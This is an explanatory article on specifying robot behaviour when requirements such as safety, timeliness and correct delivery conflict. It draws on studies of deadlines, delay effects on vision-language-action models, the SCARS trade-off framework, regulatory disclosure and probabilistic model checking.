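# Specifying acceptable robot behaviour when requirements conflict

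## What counts as correct behaviour for a robot

A robot's specification states what the robot must, should and must not do, precisely enough for someone to judge its behaviour. Engineers write specifications for most machines and programs, and use them both to build the thing and to check it. The specification for a program that sorts a list of names fits in a sentence, and every output is either right or wrong. Correct behaviour is harder to specify for robots that move among people. A delivery robot or a self-driving car has a task to do, and its owners also want it to be safe, punctual and reliable in surroundings that they do not control. In some situations, the robot cannot meet all of these requirements at once.

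*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), a survey of formal methods for autonomous systems, gives two reasons for specifying requirements precisely. Without a specification, an engineer can hardly tell whether a machine is working as intended or has a design flaw. If the specification is loose, a manufacturer may build to one reading of a requirement and learn later that the regulator reads it differently. The survey also notes that neither industry nor government had widely adopted formal specifications for these systems at the time.

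A robot might carry parcels to named people in a large building. Each trip can be judged by whether the parcel arrived, when it arrived, and who received it. The robot can do well on two of these and fail on the third. If the addressee is out, it might promptly hand the parcel to a colleague at the right desk, or wait for the addressee and deliver the parcel too late to be of use. Which outcome is better depends largely on what is in the parcel.

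A self-driving car may meet another vehicle in its lane, too close to avoid a crash by braking alone. It can stay on the road and hit the vehicle, or it can steer off the road. Its driving rules forbid both, so the list of rules is not enough to judge whether the car behaved correctly.

### Function, quality and time

Engineers use "functional properties" for what a robot does, such as bringing a parcel to a named person. Extra-functional properties, often called "non-functional requirements" or "quality attributes", describe how well it does so, and include timeliness, reliability, safety, energy use and comfort. RobMoSys, a European project on robot software, gives the example of a service robot's response time, measured from sensing to acting. Every component between sensor and motor adds a delay. Because different developers often supply those components and work separately, the total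 can easily be wrong even if none of them made a mistake.

Whether a robot behaves correctly can depend on when it acts as well as what it does. Function and timing are easier to separate in office software, where a word processor that saves a file slowly has still saved it. A brake command that arrives late has failed, because the car keeps moving while its software computes and the command no longer prevents the crash. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023), a paper on software that generates test scenes, checks a robot vacuum cleaner against the requirement that it clean more than a third of a room within five minutes. The paper writes this as $F_{[0,300]}(coverage > 1/3)$, meaning that coverage exceeds one third at some moment between 0 and 300 seconds. The time limit is part of the requirement because, without it, a vacuum cleaner far too slow to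 be useful could pass.

Standard definitions do not settle where functional requirements end and non-functional ones begin. *IVOIRE Deliverable 1.1* (2022), a project report that classifies requirements, puts timing behaviour under functional requirements and performance under non-functional ones. In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (2016), Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández took 346 requirements labelled "non-functional" or similar from 11 industrial specifications. They discarded the unusable ones, split the compound ones, and classified the resulting 530. Three quarters described behaviour, such as a limit on the delay between two railway messages. The rest concerned how engineers should build or represent the system, such as the operating system it must run on. The systems were business software and embedded systems, several of them for railways, so the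 proportion may not hold for mobile robots. Robot developers probably also label some behaviour "non-functional", though. This matters because interview studies that Eckhardt and colleagues review found that development teams often leave requirements with that label vague and without numbers, which makes them hard to test.

### What a verdict applies to

A verdict on a robot applies to a trajectory, meaning everything the robot and its surroundings did during one run, because a snapshot is seldom enough to judge by. In *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020) designed a language for writing test oracles, which are procedures that decide from a recorded trace of a drive whether the run was acceptable. Some properties in their list must hold at every moment, such as staying within the speed limit, while others require something to happen eventually,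 such as reaching the destination. Properties can also specify a duration, so that touching a lane line counts as a fault only if it lasts more than, say, three seconds. They can also specify an order of events, such as a car slowing for at least two seconds before a collision. This last requirement applies to a run that has already gone wrong, and it makes sense only if some crashes are better than others, a distinction that a pass-or-fail rule against crashing cannot express.

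Requirements can also be hard or soft. A robot must meet a hard requirement in every run, but it may meet a soft one only partly, or give it up for something more important. Most people would make "do not run into anyone" hard for the delivery robot and "arrive on time with the post" soft. This distinction doesn't help when two hard requirements conflict. If the car's specification forbids both collisions and leaving the road, without exception, then it permits no action in the situation described above and gives no grounds for preferring a careful swerve to a reckless one. Someone has to add a priority order that determines which requirement gives way.

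Some choices can be made without ranking the requirements. Suppose the delivery robot can take either of two corridors, and one is quicker and no worse in any other respect. The slower corridor is a dominated option, meaning that another option is better on at least one requirement and no worse on the others. Rejecting it doesn't require deciding how much safety a minute is worth. The disagreement is about the options that remain after the dominated ones are removed.

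### Why correctness is hard to define

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) sets out a roadmap of ten open problems, drawn up after a workshop of the British research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. The last problem is competing demands. The paper's example is an automated vehicle in a busy market square, where people wander across the road, ignoring the usual conventions. The safest course is to wait until the way is completely clear, which may take hours on a market day. Creeping forward makes better progress but puts the people in front at slightly more risk. A car that never moved would satisfy a specification that contained only safety rules. The roadmap gives a starker case from software that makes decisions about people. Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness, and some of them conflict, so no system can satisfy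 them all.

Other requirements make sense only over many runs. One railway specification in the study by Eckhardt and colleagues set a minimum for the average time between "wrong side" failures, which leave the system in a dangerous state. No single trajectory can meet or break such a requirement. If the delivery robot's specification allows it to hand a small fraction of parcels to the wrong person, the robot can meet its specification and still fail a patient by delivering their medicine to the next ward. *Understanding Intended Behavior Using Models of Low-level Signals*, a proposal for detecting faulty software, notes that many systems are nondeterministic, so the same program can behave differently from one run to the next. It says that this, together with unpredictable surroundings, makes correct behaviour hard even to define.

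Many requirements are also worded too vaguely to check easily. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (2024), a study of how people convey goals to autonomous systems, describes a spectrum of instructions. It runs from the position that a motor should hold, which is concrete and easy to check, to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm humanity. "Safe" and "considerate" are much closer to Asimov's law, as are many real traffic rules. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers who are overtaking to return to the left "as soon as you can" and adds "do not cut in", but doesn't define how soon that is or how close counts as cutting in. Another rule tells drivers not to pull out so as to make another driver slow down, and whether a car complies depends partly on what the other driver chooses to do. People cope because driving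 lessons spend much of their time on special cases, and much of the driving test checks that candidates interpret the rules in the same way. A robot's developers have to find some substitute for this training and testing.

Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) argue in *Autonomics* that even a single simple goal is hard to specify for a complex autonomous system.

And no list of situations is complete. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, ask whether the engineer of a self-driving car or a hospital delivery robot can predict everything it will meet, and give five reasons for answering no:

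- People will invent new objects after the robot ships.
- Developers skip unlikely events to save time and money, sometimes counting on bystanders to help.
- Customers will use the machine in places its developers never studied.
- The possible combinations of events outrun any testing tool.
- Attackers will look for exactly what the developers did not prepare for.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) suggests that the difficulty of defining correct behaviour is inherent to autonomous systems. According to the paper, people need these systems where circumstances are unpredictable and too varied for anyone to program each response. If developers could list every case, an ordinary program would be enough.

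Marron and colleagues suggest giving a robot broad responsibilities as well as goals. If a taxi's only goal is to drive a passenger across town, it has nothing left to do when the road closes. A taxi that is also responsible for the passenger's safety should find them a train or another cab. A factory delivery vehicle that learns that nobody is there to receive its load might reschedule the trip. The proposal came out of discussions with scientists and professionals and a student workshop, and it is an untested position. It also reintroduces vague wording, since "responsible for the passenger" needs interpreting as much as "do not cut in" does. Marron and colleagues partly address this by writing an abstract rule, such as slowing down when the situation makes no sense, and defining separately what slowing down means for each machine. On a highway it means driving at a lower speed, and on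 a factory floor it may mean stopping immediately.

### True conflicts and poor designs

When a robot breaks a requirement, its maker may say, sometimes correctly, that the requirements were impossible to meet together. Requirements truly conflict when no possible behaviour satisfies them all, so even a better robot would have to break one. If some behaviour would satisfy them all but the robot cannot produce it, the robot is poorly designed.

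A case in *SCARS* (Roy, Bag and colleagues, 2023) shows how to tell a design fault from a true conflict between requirements. A hospital robot must carry goods from one point to another within a time limit. It needs time to find the goods with its sensors, compute a route and make the delivery. Suppose the total exceeds the limit. If faster route-planning software would bring it within the limit, the design is at fault. If the only remedy is to drive through a crowded ward at a speed that endangers patients, the time limit and safety truly conflict, at least in that ward at that hour.

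Whether two of a self-driving car's rules truly conflict depends on what one holds fixed, and the starting moment matters most. Once another vehicle is too close for the car to brake in time, the car cannot satisfy both rules. If it had been driving more slowly some seconds earlier, it might have kept enough room to stop. A maker who claims a true conflict must therefore also show that the car's earlier driving did not cause it.

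An apparent conflict can also come from the specification alone. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Engineers gave this requirement to a synthesis tool, a program that tries to construct a controller guaranteed to meet a specification. The tool found that no such controller exists, because the guarantee had to hold even in the worst case, where the walls move and hit the robot. The result changed once the specification included the assumption that walls stay where they are, which a person would have made without noticing.

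### How conflicts depend on context

Roy and colleagues' SCARS framework helps developers find conflicts among extra-functional requirements before anyone builds the robot. Its sense of "conflict" is weaker than the one above, because two requirements conflict whenever meeting one better means meeting the other worse. Speed and battery life may conflict in this sense without either falling below what the owner needs. How strongly they conflict depends on where the robot is, and the main idea of SCARS is to make developers write that down.

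They begin by describing the robot's components and their functions, such as fetching clothes from a rack and delivering them to a washer. They give each extra-functional requirement a measure with a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value, and rate from 1 to 10 how much each function depends on that requirement. Next they list contexts such as dim light or a heavy crowd, combine them into scenarios, and state how the values change in each. In one example, a robot's most likely availability drops from 85 per cent to 70 per cent when the light is dim and the crowd is thin. The tool then makes a separate copy of the specification for each scenario and looks up every pair of requirements in a catalogue of known conflicts. Roy and colleagues compiled this catalogue from earlier literature and expert advice.

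The tool estimates the risk of each conflict between two requirements. For each requirement, it computes an expected value that gives the most likely figure four times the weight of either extreme. A response time between 2 and 10, most likely 5, yields (2 + 10 + 4 × 5) / 6, or 5.33. The tool rescales this to run from 0 to 1 and inverts it, because a shorter response is better, which gives a score of 0.58. The conflict is low-risk if both requirements score above 0.5, moderate-risk if only one does, and high-risk if neither does. The risk class determines whether one requirement's score falls linearly, polynomially or exponentially as the other's rises. In a low-risk example with availability at 0.59 and response time at 0.61, raising the availability score by 0.1 lowers the response time score by about 0.011. A genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly recombines the best candidates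 found so far, then looks for a good compromise and returns a target value for each requirement in each scenario.

These penalty curves are assumptions, and the exponential one is odd. Its value is always at least 1, the top of the scale, so any improvement to one requirement in a high-risk pair would wipe out the other.

Roy and colleagues tried the method on a simulated iRobot Create 3, a small wheeled robot for teaching. It drove from a starting point to a pickup point, paused there (it has no arm to lift anything), and drove on to a drop-off point. They ran 100 random sets of points in a model home and 100 in a model hospital, and defined the scenarios by how many obstacles lay before and after the pickup. The table shows the scenarios with no obstacles before the pickup. Speeds are the tool's settings for the second leg, and times are averages in the simulator's units.

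| Obstacles after pickup | Home: speed | Home: time | Home: cases | Hospital: speed | Hospital: time | Hospital: cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 48 | 42 | 0.46 | 160 | 52 |
| One | 0.30 | 82 | 33 | 0.32 | 193 | 17 |
| Two | 0.24 | 123 | 2 | 0.31 | 213 | 3 |

Response time and battery use stayed within the computed limits in nearly every run. The exceptions were a few runs without obstacles and one slight overrun with three obstacles. This is limited support because the ranges behind the limits came from trips between extreme points of the map, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a short trip can finish far below its limit. They also did not report runs at other speeds, so the test cannot show that the chosen speeds were the best.

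Safety was also missing from the specification, because the simulator offers it only as three fixed settings and the tool accepts only numbers. The developers instead lowered the speeds near obstacles to soften any impact. In the simulation the robot bumped into an obstacle, backed off and went round it, and such a run could still count as a success. That may be tolerable when a light robot hits a sofa, but the obstacles never moved, and Roy and colleagues leave people walking about the room to future work. The analyst also has to supply the scenarios and most of the values by hand, so the robot has no target values for a situation the analyst did not list.

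## When a late answer is a wrong answer

Roy and colleagues' SCARS tool scores response time on a sliding scale, so every reduction counts as an improvement. That is reasonable for fetching laundry, but not for braking, where a late response is a failure. An engineer specifying timeliness has to state when timing starts, what must be finished when it ends, and what a late result is worth.

*Real-Time scheduling* (2015) defines a task as a computation that some input triggers repeatedly, such as finding pedestrians in each new camera image. Its deadline is the longest delay allowed between the input and the finished result. Each run of the task is a job, so a detector that handles 20 images a second runs 20 jobs a second.

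### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Engineers sort deadlines by the value of a late result. They set a hard deadline where lateness does harm, as with a brake command, and every job with a hard deadline must meet it. To guarantee this, they need to know the longest time each computation could take and show that all the computations sharing the processor still finish in time. *A Framework for Automated Competitive Analysis of On-line Scheduling of Firm-Deadline Tasks* (2014) defines a firm deadline as one where a late job does no harm but has no value. For example, a gripper that closes after an item on a conveyor belt has gone by achieves nothing, but it does no harm if nothing else is in the way. After a soft deadline, a result loses value gradually. *Schedulability Test for Soft Real-Time Systems under Multiprocessor Environment* (2012) describes the typical pattern as a decay from a positive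 value to zero or below. A report that a corridor is crowded, for instance, might lose value as people move on.

A time-utility function expresses the same idea by plotting a result's value against its completion time. For a firm deadline, the curve is flat until the deadline, then drops to zero and stays there. For a hard deadline, it drops far below zero, because a late result is worse than none. For a soft deadline, it slopes down after the deadline. *Measurement-based Efficient Resource Allocation with Demand-Side Adjustments* (2017) uses a hill-shaped curve for multimedia and control software. This curve peaks where the response time equals the deadline, so an early result is also worth less. A robot arm lowering a bowl onto a moving plate needs a curve like this, because it can let go too soon as well as too late.

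The level line with a drop to zero has a simple formula, which *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (2013) gives for a result worth $k$ until the deadline $a$:

$$V(t) = \begin{cases} k & t \leq a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With this curve, maximising expected value means maximising the probability of finishing by the deadline, and average speed doesn't matter. Suppose the deadline is 100 ms. One program always takes 90 ms. Another takes 20 ms nine times in ten and 300 ms otherwise, for an average of 48 ms. The second is much faster on average, but it misses a tenth of its deadlines, while the first misses none.

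A robot planning a path around a standing pedestrian may not know its deadline, because it cannot predict when that person will start walking. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022), which is about comparing algorithms by how long they run, shows that an uncertain deadline turns the sudden drop in value into a smooth decline. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment up to $\kappa_0$, the expected value of an answer at time $t$ falls in a straight line, $1 - t/\kappa_0$. A value of one half at the midpoint can therefore mean that the answer is half as good by then, or that it is fully useful half the time and useless the rest. Safety engineers need to know which, because in the second case the average hides the failures.

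Setting a deadline involves judging when an action is valuable. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* compares a deadline with a starter's pistol. Both mark a moment in time, and they differ only in whether acting is valuable before that moment or after it. We therefore cannot tell from a log of a robot's actions and their times that the robot was late unless someone has specified what acting at each time was worth.

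### How many misses a robot can tolerate

Many control programs can cope with an occasional late result because the next one follows a fraction of a second later. A weakly hard requirement allows at most $m$ missed deadlines in any $k$ consecutive jobs. A hard deadline is the special case with $m = 0$ and $k = 1$, as *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024) notes. *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023) gives an example in which a task misses its first two deadlines, which breaks a limit of one miss in any four consecutive jobs but stays within a limit of two.

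A limit on the average miss rate permits much more than a limit on misses in any fixed number of consecutive jobs. Suppose a car's software computes a new brake command every 50 ms, or 72,000 times an hour, and misses 1 per cent of its deadlines. If the 720 misses are spread evenly, each leaves the car without a fresh command for an extra 50 ms, in which it travels 1 m at 20 m/s. If they come in a row, it goes 36 seconds without one. The average is the same in both cases, but a weakly hard limit of one miss in any 100 consecutive jobs rules out the second. *Dawn of the Dead(line Misses)* (2024) analyses the miss rate for soft tasks, where an average may be all that matters. *SAW* (2020), which presents a tool for checking weakly hard systems, distinguishes soft deadlines, which permit any miss, from weakly hard limits, which can support a mathematical guarantee that the system stays safe.

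The wording of the limit matters too. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) lists four forms, some of which count misses in any order and some only misses in a row. A task that repeatedly misses two deadlines and then meets one stays within a limit of two misses in a row, but it loses two-thirds of its results and would break a limit of two misses in any four consecutive deadlines.

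The specification must also state what the robot does when a result is late. In the systems that *SAW* analyses, the software abandons the late computation and sends a control input of zero. If a car is already braking, an input of zero could release the brakes, while repeating the last command would keep them on. The number of missed deadlines that is safe could therefore depend on which rule the software follows.

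### Answers that improve with time

An anytime algorithm returns a usable answer early and improves it if given more time. A route planner might quickly find some path to the destination, then spend the remaining time shortening it. A deadline alone is a poor specification, because the planner could meet it by immediately returning a terrible route. The specification has to state both the least acceptable quality and the latest acceptable time. It also needs a fallback for when time runs out before the answer is good enough.

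Deciding how to use the available time also takes time. *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* describes a program that reworks a problem into an easier form before solving it. Time spent reworking the problem leaves less time to solve it, so a more sophisticated method can make the program less likely to finish by the deadline.

Quality is harder to define than time, as recent robot software shows. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a short sequence of robot movements. Some of these models start from random numbers and refine them into movements over several steps. *vla.cpp* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running such models on different hardware, and reports tests of NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 with between 1 and 16 steps. Computation time rose from about 38 ms to 126 ms, while success stayed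 between 95 and 99 out of 100 simulated runs and showed no upward trend. The one-step movements succeeded in 99 runs, although they differed considerably from the four-step ones in places.

Nguyen and colleagues fixed the number of steps before each run and did not interrupt the model partway, so this was not quite an anytime algorithm. But the result suggests that engineers should set the minimum acceptable quality by whether the robot completes its task. A rule requiring the movements to closely match a more refined version could have rejected an output that worked. The objects in these simulations stood still, so longer computation only delayed the robot.

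### What a fifth of a second costs a car

A car keeps moving while it processes sensor data. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), braking at 8 m/s², it needs $20^2 / (2 \times 8) = 25$ m to stop. Suppose its engineers can choose between a detector that takes 50 ms to recognise an obstacle and a more accurate one that takes 250 ms. The car travels 1 m during the first delay and 5 m during the second, which brings the total stopping distance to 26 m or 30 m. The more accurate detector makes up for its extra delay only if it recognises the obstacle at least 4 m farther away.

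If both detectors recognise the obstacle at 28 m, the car with the fast one stops 2 m short of it. The car with the slow one has 23 m left when it starts to brake, and hits the obstacle at about 5.7 m/s (20 km/h). To make up for its extra 0.2 seconds, the slow detector must recognise obstacles from farther away, by a distance equal to the car's speed multiplied by 0.2 seconds. That distance is 1 m at 5 m/s and 6 m at 30 m/s, so the detector that works better in a car park may be the wrong choice for a motorway.

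The latest acceptable time also changes from moment to moment. If the obstacle comes into view at distance $d$, the car at 20 m/s has $(d - 25)/20$ seconds before it must brake. That is 250 ms at 30 m and 100 ms at 27 m. Below 25 m, no detector is fast enough. The same arithmetic limits how many deadlines the detector can miss. With the fast detector and an obstacle it can recognise at 30 m, the car has 4 m to spare. Each late result uses up 1 m, so the detector can miss three deadlines in a row and the car will still stop 1 m short of the obstacle.

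These figures assume that the camera takes an image just as the obstacle comes into range. If each detector finishes one image before starting the next, an obstacle that appears just after one image will not show up until the next. The longest delay is then 100 ms for the fast detector and 500 ms for the accurate one, and the accurate one must detect obstacles 8 m farther away to make up for the difference. Engineers could also run both, so that the car starts braking on the quick result and releases the brakes if the slower one does not confirm the obstacle. Passengers and the driver behind would have to put up with some needless braking.

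Researchers on driving software began studying this problem around 2020. Streaming perception, a test method, compares a detector's output with where objects are when the output is ready, so a slow detector scores lower if objects move while it is processing. Pylot, a research driving system, let engineers swap components and study how their speed and accuracy affected the driving. A later system, D3, allowed deadlines to change with the car's surroundings, as the formula above requires.

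### Measured delays on robots

Vision-language-action models are large and often slow, so researchers have measured how the delay affects performance. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) added delays of 0 to 250 ms to three of these models in simulation and had them handle moving objects, running each setting 200 times. In the basic set-up, the robot made five movements of 50 ms each, then stood still while the model computed the next ones.

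A 100 ms delay affected some tasks more than others when $\pi_{0.5}$, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, had to deal with a target moving at 0.1 m/s. Success at placing a bowl on a moving plate fell from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent, while success at picking up a moving bowl fell from 86.5 to 74 per cent. When the target barely moved, even a 200 ms delay changed success by only a few percentage points. Wen and colleagues extended the time limit to make up for the waiting, so the limit did not cause these losses.

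They trace the losses to two causes. The first is that the robot acts on old information. The bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, but the plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms, so the robot aims at where the plate used to be. The second is that the pauses slow the arm. The models move it at about the same speed however fast the target moves, and when it was carrying an item to a moving basket, pauses of 200 ms cut its average approach speed by 34 per cent. The arm fell behind the basket, even though the 12.2 cm opening left room for poor aim.

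Wen and colleagues combine the two causes in a formula that treats delay as if it made the target faster. They multiply the target's speed by

$$\lambda = 1 + a\,\frac{s - s_0}{s_0} + b\,\frac{I}{H}$$

and look up the success rate measured at that higher speed without delay. Here $s$ is the average age of the images behind the robot's movements, $s_0$ is their age without added delay, and $I/H$ is the waiting time per unit of movement. They fit $a$ and $b$ to each model and task. For $\pi_{0.5}$ and the moving plate, $a$ is 0.33 and $b$ is 0.32. A delay of 100 ms doubles the age of the images and adds 0.4 units of waiting per unit of movement, so $\lambda$ is about 1.46. A plate moving at 0.1 m/s is then as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 m/s with no delay. Predictions for delays left out of the fitting missed the measured success rates by 5.7 percentage points on average (a root-mean-square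 error). This is useful for a specification, because an engineer can turn a required success rate and a target speed into a maximum delay.

Better scheduling can recover much of the loss. With a 200 ms delay and a basket moving at 0.1 m/s, letting the robot move while the model computes, instead of pausing, raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success from 48.5 to 81.5 per cent. GR00T-N1.7 gained only 2 points, but it often missed the basket even when the basket was nearly still and there was no delay. Looking more often also helped, because the age of the information mattered more than the delay of any single computation. With a 50 ms delay and constant updates, $\pi_{0.5}$ placed the bowl on a faster plate 70 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent when it had no delay but updated only every five movements.

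Together with the simulations, smaller tests on real robots suggest that delay causes most harm when something else is moving. Nguyen and colleagues added delays of up to two seconds to GR00T-N1.7 on an ALOHA robot in almost still scenes, and it still succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at every setting. Wen and colleagues also tested a real arm, with five runs per setting. It never failed with a still target, but when it had to grasp a small bag moving at 2 cm/s, raising the delay from 267 to 467 ms reduced its successes from three to none. *ElegantVLA* (2026) used a real Franka arm to test a method for reducing computation, with ten trials per task. The number of successes rose on only two of six tasks, both with moving targets. None of these samples is large enough to establish a success rate.

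A robot can be late even when nothing around it is moving. Nguyen and colleagues ran a cup-moving task on a UR10e arm with four different computers, whose delays ranged from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds. The arm succeeded 12 to 15 times out of 20 with each computer, and its success rate did not consistently rise or fall with the delay. But it spent 8 per cent of its time waiting with the fastest computer and 73 per cent with the slowest, so the same movements took about three and a half times as long with the slowest. As with the robot vacuum cleaner, a specification would need a time limit to distinguish the two.

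A robot that moves faster can complete fewer tasks in a given time if it also fails more often. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), on speeding up a robot's movements without retraining its model, derives the success rate a faster robot needs to break even. For example, a robot that takes 10 seconds per attempt and succeeds 90 per cent of the time completes 5.4 tasks a minute. If it cuts each attempt to 8 seconds but succeeds only 70 per cent of the time, it completes 5.25. The loss would be greater if failed attempts lasted until a time limit, as all of them did in that paper's data.

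A delay experiment does not always show how much delay a robot can tolerate. In *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software*, Katz, Timperley and Le Goues (2022) delayed the messages that tell a simulated Husky, a wheeled outdoor robot, how far it has moved. On one route, the robot's average closest distance to the target points rose from 1.2 m to 6.8 m. Delays of 4 ms and one second gave nearly the same result. The method of inserting the delay may therefore have caused the increase, so these figures cannot be used to set a limit.

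### Opening the trade-off to regulators

The engineers who choose a car's detector also choose how much accuracy to give up for speed, and people outside the company seldom learn about that choice. Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, argue that regulators should be able to examine it. They describe a self-driving car as a network of sensors with different views of the road. One camera may show a pedestrian who isn't yet visible to another. Reconciling the views takes time, and the car often has to act before it has finished. Cooper and Levy use "accuracy" to mean this agreement between parts of the system, which computer scientists call consistency.

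Cooper and Levy argue that how a car balances speed and accuracy affects both its safety and its usefulness, so the balance is a choice about public values even though it is hidden in software. Public bodies already make similar choices. The US drug regulator waits for clinical trials before it approves a medicine, while the road safety regulator lets manufacturers certify their own cars and relies mainly on recalls. If only manufacturers can see the balance, they decide a public question without public scrutiny. Cooper and Levy therefore ask computer scientists to build tools that expose it. Regulators could use these tools to set standards before cars go on sale. After a crash, investigators could use them to tell an unavoidable compromise from a bug, so a manufacturer could not misrepresent one as the other. Cooper and Levy cite Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests as a reason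 not to take manufacturers at their word.

Cooper and Levy's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. By their account, its sensors gave conflicting information for more than six seconds, and the car did not resolve the conflict in time to brake. They acknowledge other failures, including an inattentive safety driver. Even on their account, the case is a poor illustration of a trade-off between speed and accuracy, because six seconds is 24 times as long as the slower detector in the braking example needs. The car lacked a rule for what to do while it was unsure, such as slowing down, which Cooper and Levy think would probably have been safe. A regulator could require such a rule without measuring the trade-off.

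Sensors can also agree and still be wrong, as when two cameras both classify an occupied road as empty. In the braking example, the outcome depended on how far away the detector could recognise an obstacle, which a tool that measured only agreement would not measure.

In Wen and colleagues' robot measurements, a 100 ms delay lowered performance by 31 percentage points on one task and 12.5 on another, so a regulator who knew only the delay would know little about the risk. Cooper and Levy compare the balance between speed and accuracy to a dial that a car may need to turn as conditions change, taking more time on an empty country road and less on a busy street. A useful standard would therefore have to specify results under stated conditions, such as stopping for a pedestrian at a given speed and distance.

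Cooper and Levy also treat the trade-off as inherent. That is true of a system that is already as good as it can be, but real systems often have room to improve. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, 16 refinement steps took more than three times as long as one step and brought no clear gain in success. If that holds in use, the slower setting has no benefit to offset the delay, and a regulator can object to it on that ground alone. This is a better reason for disclosure than the Uber crash. Cooper and Levy also claim that such standards would encourage innovation, but they base this on comparisons with seat belts and airbags, and nobody had tested it on self-driving cars when they wrote.

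Detailed logging also uses computing power that the car needs for driving. Cooper and Levy acknowledge this and call for standards on what to log. The braking example suggests that an investigator could work out whether the car was late from a short record of the car's speed, the distance to the obstacle, and the times at which the camera took the image, the detector recognised the obstacle and the software commanded the brakes. To find out whether a different detector would have been in time, the investigator would also need the images to run through it.

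## Delivering reliably, on time and to the right recipient

A delivery robot has to get each parcel to the right person on time, and preventing one kind of failure often makes another more likely. A robot that checks who is at the door takes longer and will turn away some people who should have received the parcel. Leaving the parcel outside is faster, but anyone can take it.

Hospitals face the same problem with medicines. *An Overview of the Current State and Perspectives of Pharmacy Robot* describes the "five rights" checklist they use, which requires that the right patient get the right medicine, in the right dose, by the right route, at the right time. The checklist doesn't rank these requirements for cases where a nurse or robot can get either the patient or the time right, but not both.

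### Requirements that contain a probability

An owner can require that the right person receive the parcel within ten minutes with probability at least 0.9. Requiring every parcel to arrive on time would not be sensible, because addressees go out and lifts break down. *A Fuzzy Approach to Qualification in Design Exploration* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2017) describes a probabilistic requirement like this as useful for tasks that a robot must do but that outside disturbances can prevent.

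The requirement should also state which trips the probability covers. If half the trips go to a ward where the robot always succeeds and half to a ward where it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the average success rate is 90 per cent, but patients on the second ward get worse service than that.

Engineers write such requirements in probabilistic temporal logic, a notation for how likely something is to happen and by when. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give the example $P_{\geq 0.8}[F^{\leq 10}\, goal]$ for a robot that must reach a goal. As in the robot vacuum cleaner's requirement, $F$ means "at some point". The superscript sets the limit at ten steps, and the subscript sets the lowest acceptable probability. If each step stands for a minute, the delivery requirement becomes

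$$P_{\geq 0.9}[F^{\leq 10}\, right],$$

where $right$ labels every situation in which the addressee has the parcel.

This formula still counts a run as a success if a colleague opens the parcel in the third minute and passes it on to the addressee in the ninth. The engineer can rule that out with the "until" operator, writing $P_{\geq 0.9}[\neg wrong\; U^{\leq 10}\, right]$, which requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the addressee receives the parcel within ten minutes and nobody else holds it first. A separate formula, $P_{\leq 0.005}[F\, wrong]$, caps the probability of a wrong delivery at 0.5 per cent.

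The same notation works for messages between computers. Lecture slides from PRISM, a widely used program for checking such formulas, include $send \rightarrow P_{\geq 0.95}[true\; U^{\leq 10}\, deliver]$. This formula requires that whenever a component sends a message, the probability that it arrives within ten steps is at least 0.95. The arrow means that timing starts when the message is sent, whereas with the plain delivery formula, whoever builds the model chooses when it starts.

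### How a model checker computes the probability

A probabilistic model checker computes whether a formula holds in a model of the robot and its surroundings. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which lists the situations the robot can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result of each action. In the small grid that Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker use as an example, a robot that tries to move east from one square succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays where it is. The probability that it moves within three attempts is $1 - 0.4^3$, or 0.936.

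The calculation is harder when the robot has choices. Suppose it reaches the addressee's room with three minutes left. In each minute it can ask for the addressee, who comes with probability 0.4, or it can leave the parcel at the room, where the addressee finds it in time with probability 0.8. (To keep the arithmetic short, the 0.8 doesn't depend on the time left.)

The model checker works backwards from the deadline. With one minute left, asking gives 0.4 and leaving the parcel gives 0.8, so leaving it is better. With two minutes left, the robot can ask and, if nobody comes, still leave the parcel in the last minute. That gives $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.88$. In general, the best probability with $k$ minutes left is

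$$V_k = \max(0.8,\; 0.4 + 0.6\,V_{k-1}), \qquad V_0 = 0,$$

and $V_3$ comes to 0.928. A real model checker repeats this step for every situation in the model, a method known as value iteration.

The best plan is therefore to ask twice and then leave the parcel, which meets the 0.9 requirement. But suppose someone else takes one in ten of the parcels left at rooms. The probability of a wrong delivery is then $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.036$, about seven times the cap of 0.005. If the robot only asks and never leaves the parcel, there are no wrong deliveries, but the probability of success falls to $1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$. A model checker given only the on-time formula will choose the plan with wrong deliveries because the formula doesn't penalise them.

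Engineers can use the same model for verification and synthesis. In verification, they check whether the formula holds under every strategy, meaning every way the robot could make its choices. The on-time formula fails verification because a robot that only asks scores 0.784. In synthesis, they look for one strategy that satisfies the formula, and the model checker returns the plan above. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe methods that look for a strategy satisfying several formulas at once, so an engineer can include the cap on wrong deliveries from the start.

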